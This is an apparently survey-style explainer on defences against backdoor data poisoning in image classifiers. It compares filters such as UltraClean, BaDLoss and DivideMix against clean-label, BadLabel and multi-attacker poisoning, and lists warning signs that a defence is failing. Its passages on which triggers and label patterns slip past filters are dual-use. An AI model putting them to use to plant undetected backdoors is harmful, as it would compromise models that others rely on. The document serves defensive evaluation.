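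The poisoned models started 2.06 points below the controls. Xu and colleagues do not subtract this gap from the reported loss to isolate the effect of removing the backdoor, and the data do not show how much of the gap the defence would have closed anyway. Subtracting it would give a loss of 0.88 points for fine-tuning and −1.31 for SAU, and the negative figure would imply that removing a backdoor improved the model.

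The control also exposed a mistake in the benchmark. Training normally ends with smaller steps, which raises accuracy. For WaNet, IAB and one other attack, BackdoorBench's settings put the first reduction in step size at epoch 100 of a 100-epoch run, so it never happened. The resulting models were undertrained, so a defence that included further training seemed to improve them. On never-poisoned controls with the WaNet settings, fine-tuning and two related defences raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points, but with a normal schedule they lowered it by 0.78. Giving BadNets the faulty schedule changed a 0.50-point loss in accuracy to a 2.08-point gain. Xu and colleagues read 48 defence papers in full and found that two based a claim of no lost accuracy on these undertrained models.

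Xu and colleagues' controls contained some poisoned images, because BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero. Most had ten, and they kept only controls with an attack success rate below 5%. Using no poisoned images changed the tare by at most 0.35 points. That is small compared with SAU's tare of 2.70, but it means that fine-tuning's tare of 0.13 may be zero.

### What published tests leave out

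Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025, and found that researchers rarely run a full test. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence, and about 5% reported running time. Most did not discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor. Few papers tested clean-label attacks, and the most commonly tested attacks were BadNets and Blend, both from 2017.

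Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with 15 defences, five attacks, four network designs and three datasets. They used each defence's default settings. This is realistic for a defender who cannot tune against an unknown trigger, but it probably understates what some methods can do. Results on easy data did not carry over to harder data. Two defences kept clean accuracy above 90% and attack success low on MNIST, but on ImageNet-1K they either lost most of their accuracy or failed to run.

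Only Meta-Sift worked at that scale, keeping attack success to 1% or less with clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%. But on CIFAR-100 it stopped the clean-label attack Narcissus only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets test ten times on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them.

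The review shows why readers should be cautious about results for specialised defences, but none of the 15 defences it tested was a standard noisy-label method such as co-teaching or DivideMix.

### Clean-label attacks

Clean-label attacks are the main test of the analogy between backdoor poisoning and label noise, because every label is correct and a perfect label corrector would return the poisoned dataset unchanged. Reweighting with a trusted set would give a bird image containing a trigger the same weight as any other bird image. Abbasi and colleagues add that the poisoned images lie close to genuine examples of their class, so simple searches for outliers can miss them too.

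There seem to be no published tests of co-teaching, noise-robust losses, unmodified DivideMix or trusted-set reweighting against clean-label backdoors. Even when an attack uses wrong labels, noisy-label methods can fail. Xu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind TARE, tried five of these methods against their label-only attack, and none defended effectively.

Several specialised defences stop at least one clean-label attack. The table gives attack success rates from Zhao and Wressnegger's tests of the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10 with half of the target class poisoned.

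| Defence | Signal other than a wrong label | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Very low loss early in training | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| HARVEY | Low loss in a deliberately backdoored network | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection | Low entropy over many epochs | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| The Victim and The Beneficiary | Low entropy after one epoch | 1.1% | 13.0% |
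| Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense | Poor fit to features learned without labels | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Adaptively Splitting Dataset | Sharp fall in loss during a trial epoch | 1.3% | Not reported |

The first four defences rely on the trigger being easy to learn, which it can be even when the labels are correct. The fifth benefits from the label-consistent attack's perturbations, which make a network slightly less confident in the correct label for a bird. An attack that left the bird recognisable would not provide this signal. Good results against the label-consistent attack are therefore only weak evidence that the defences work against clean-label attacks in general.

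Zhao and Lao, in *UltraClean*, use a property that has nothing to do with labels or learning speed. They train a network on the suspect data, then smooth each training image with two standard noise filters. Smoothing should change the network's prediction more if the prediction depends on a fine trigger pattern. If $v$ is the list of class probabilities for the original image, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are those for the smoothed copies, the score is

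$$s = \lVert v-v_1\rVert_1 + \lVert v-v_2\rVert_1.$$

For example, suppose the network assigns "bird" a probability of 95% for a poisoned image and 40% for each of its two smoothed copies, with the remaining probability on one other class. Each distance is then 1.1, and the image's score is 2.2. An ordinary bird image whose prediction falls from 95% to 90% on both copies scores 0.2. The defender discards the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

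The results depend heavily on how many images the defender discards. The test of the label-consistent attack used CIFAR-10, and the test of the SIG attack, which overlays a wave pattern on images, used pictures of traffic signs.

| Share discarded | Label-consistent: poison caught | Attack success | SIG: poison caught | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 51.5% |
| 10% | 88.8% | 75.0% | 9.5% | 40.1% |
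| 20% | 94.7% | 52.9% | 25.0% | 10.7% |
| 30% | 97.4% | 1.6% | 39.9% | 1.9% |

The filter caught 94.7% of the 2,000 poisoned images in the label-consistent attack, but 107 remained and the trigger still worked more than half the time. A defender who judged the filter by its detection rate would have stopped too early.

Against the SIG attack, the filter did little better than chance at finding poisoned images, yet attack success fell almost to zero. Discarding 10% of the images at random would remove about 10% of the poison, and the filter did no better at that setting. At 30%, it did only slightly better than chance. Clean accuracy also fell, from 95.5% to 88.5%. The filter may have found the most influential poisoned images, or the attack may simply fail when so much data is removed. A control that deletes the same number of images at random would help to separate these explanations, and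 any test of a filter should include one.

The defence's effectiveness also depended on the target class. Zhao and Lao ran SIG against ten traffic-sign classes in turn, specifying the poisoned class to the filter each time. Attack success after the defence ranged from 0% to 61.9%.

Here is how the clean-label results compare across attacks:

| Attack | Worked | Failed or had a high cost |
|---|---|---|
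| Label-consistent | The six defences above, on CIFAR-10 | Loss filter on ordinary features followed by MixMatch: 98.5% attack success |
| SIG | *UltraClean*, for some target classes | Spectral signatures, for most target classes |
| Hidden trigger, ImageNet | *UltraClean*: 0% attack success after discarding 4% | Spectral signatures found no poison in eight of ten classes |
| Freq, 0.3% poison | Distance from trusted images | Lowest-loss rule and label check |
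| Narcissus, CIFAR-100 | None without a large loss of accuracy | Trap and Replace: about 22% attack success, 53% clean accuracy |

Trap and Replace, one of the defences in Abad and colleagues' experiments, confines the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender can then replace.

A defender can test whether a defence depends on wrong labels by planting the same trigger in two ways, once on relabelled images from other classes and once on correctly labelled images from the target class. If the defence stops only the first attack, it depends on the labels being wrong. The second, clean-label attack must succeed without the defence for the comparison to be valid, so it may need a higher poisoning rate or a different trigger.

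### Wrong labels that the network learns first

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) showed in *BadLabel* that label noise can defeat small-loss selection without a trigger or any other change to the images. Human labelling mistakes tend to fall on ambiguous images near the boundary between two classes. BadLabel puts wrong labels on images far from the boundary, where they form clusters, so the network can fit many of them together. When 40% of CIFAR-10's labels were changed in this way, the wrong labels had a lower loss than the correct ones after five epochs.

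The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten epochs.

| Method | Symmetric, 40% | BadLabel, 40% | Symmetric, 60% | BadLabel, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.8% | 55.7% | 41.4% | 35.7% |
| Co-teaching | 84.7% | 55.5% | 58.0% | 13.0% |
| DivideMix | 94.7% | 57.7% | 94.6% | 16.2% |
| Robust DivideMix | 94.7% | 86.0% | 94.1% | 73.3% |

At 40% label noise, co-teaching and DivideMix lose nearly all their advantage over ordinary training. At 60% they do much worse than ordinary training, presumably because they keep the wrong labels and discard the right ones. A strong backdoor likewise makes them do worse than ordinary training.

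Robust DivideMix is Zhang and colleagues' own remedy. After a short warm-up, it shifts every label slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The loss rises more for wrong labels than for correct ones, so the examples can again be usefully ranked by loss. The method uses this ranking to select its first clean examples, then trains with MixMatch. However, it did worse than ordinary DivideMix with 40% asymmetric noise, reaching 84.0% compared with 93.5%.

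BadLabel is a useful stress test of the selection rule, although it is not a backdoor. It has no trigger, needs far more wrong labels than most backdoor attacks, and lowers clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues have published their altered labels, so a practitioner can test a noisy-label method on them before adding any trigger. A method that fails this test depends on wrong labels being slow to learn, and a strong backdoor will probably defeat it too.

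### Several attackers at once

More than one attacker may poison a dataset collected from the web, since anyone can add images to it. Alex and colleagues applied seven attacks to CIFAR-10 at once, each with its own target class. Only SIG was a clean-label attack. In total, they poisoned about 8% of the images. An undefended network learned all seven attacks to some degree, with an average success rate of 81.1%. Its clean accuracy was 91.8%, high enough that it didn't suggest a problem.

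Across six existing defences, the attacks still had an average success rate of 61.7%. One defence, a version of Anti-Backdoor Learning, deletes the 15% of images with the lowest loss and trains a new network. Against the combined attacks, it reduced the frequency-based trigger's success rate to 14.9%, but the patch and both blended triggers still worked at least 94% of the time. When the frequency-based trigger was used alone, it succeeded 98.7% of the time against the same defence. Success or failure against a single attack therefore did not predict the result against the combination.

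Alex and colleagues propose a defence called BaDLoss, which avoids having to guess whether poison is learned early or late. It records the loss on every image over 30 epochs and compares the whole curve with the curves of 250 trusted images in the same training run. If $\mathbf{s}_i$ is the list of losses for image $i$ and $N_i$ is the set of the 50 most similar trusted curves, the suspicion score is the average distance

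$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{\mathbf{g}\in N_i}\lVert\mathbf{s}_i-\mathbf{g}\rVert_2.$$

The defender discards the 40% of images with the highest scores and trains a new network. With all seven attacks present, the average attack success rate fell to 8.0% and clean accuracy fell to 88.4%. SIG accounted for most of the remaining successes and still worked 33.5% of the time. When SIG was the only attack, BaDLoss did not reduce its success rate, which was 18.9% without the defence and 19.9% with it. An attack whose loss curve resembles that of ordinary images can evade this defence, whether or not its images are labelled correctly.

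BaDLoss's fixed discard rate also reduced accuracy on clean data. When each attack appeared alone, usually with about 1% poison, average clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.1%. A defender testing for several attackers should give each planted trigger its own images and target class, and report every success rate separately, since the average can be low even when one backdoor still works.

### Signs of failure

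Some results should make a defender distrust a defence even when its headline figures look good.

- **Accuracy lost in one class.** With ten equal classes, a loss of 20 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only two. The filter may have discarded most of the genuine examples of that class along with the poison, or rejected a class that is rare or hard to learn. Alex and colleagues warn that their method may do this to minority classes. The same loss in the control shows that the defence causes it without any planted poison.
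- **Results that depend on a tuned discard rate.** If attack success is 2% at one setting and 50% at the next, the defender cannot know which result applies to an unknown trigger. Some published settings use information that no defender has. In Xu and colleagues' TARE experiments, a pruning defence called ANP chose its threshold by looking at attack success on the test set. Under a rule that could not see attack success, its cost on the BadNets control rose from 2.5 to 6.4 points.
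- **Attack success and clean accuracy that fall together.** A frequency-based filter in Alex and colleagues' test cut average attack success on CIFAR-10 from 81.1% to 28.5%. Its clean accuracy was 9.8%, about what random guessing would achieve.
- **Accuracy that rises after the defence.** The undefended model may have been undertrained. Running the defence on the control will show whether the gain has anything to do with poison.
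- **One bad run among several good ones.** An average hides this, so the defender should look at every run. If the defence fails once in five attempts on a known trigger, a single training run on the real data carries a similar risk, and clean accuracy will not reveal which kind of run it was.
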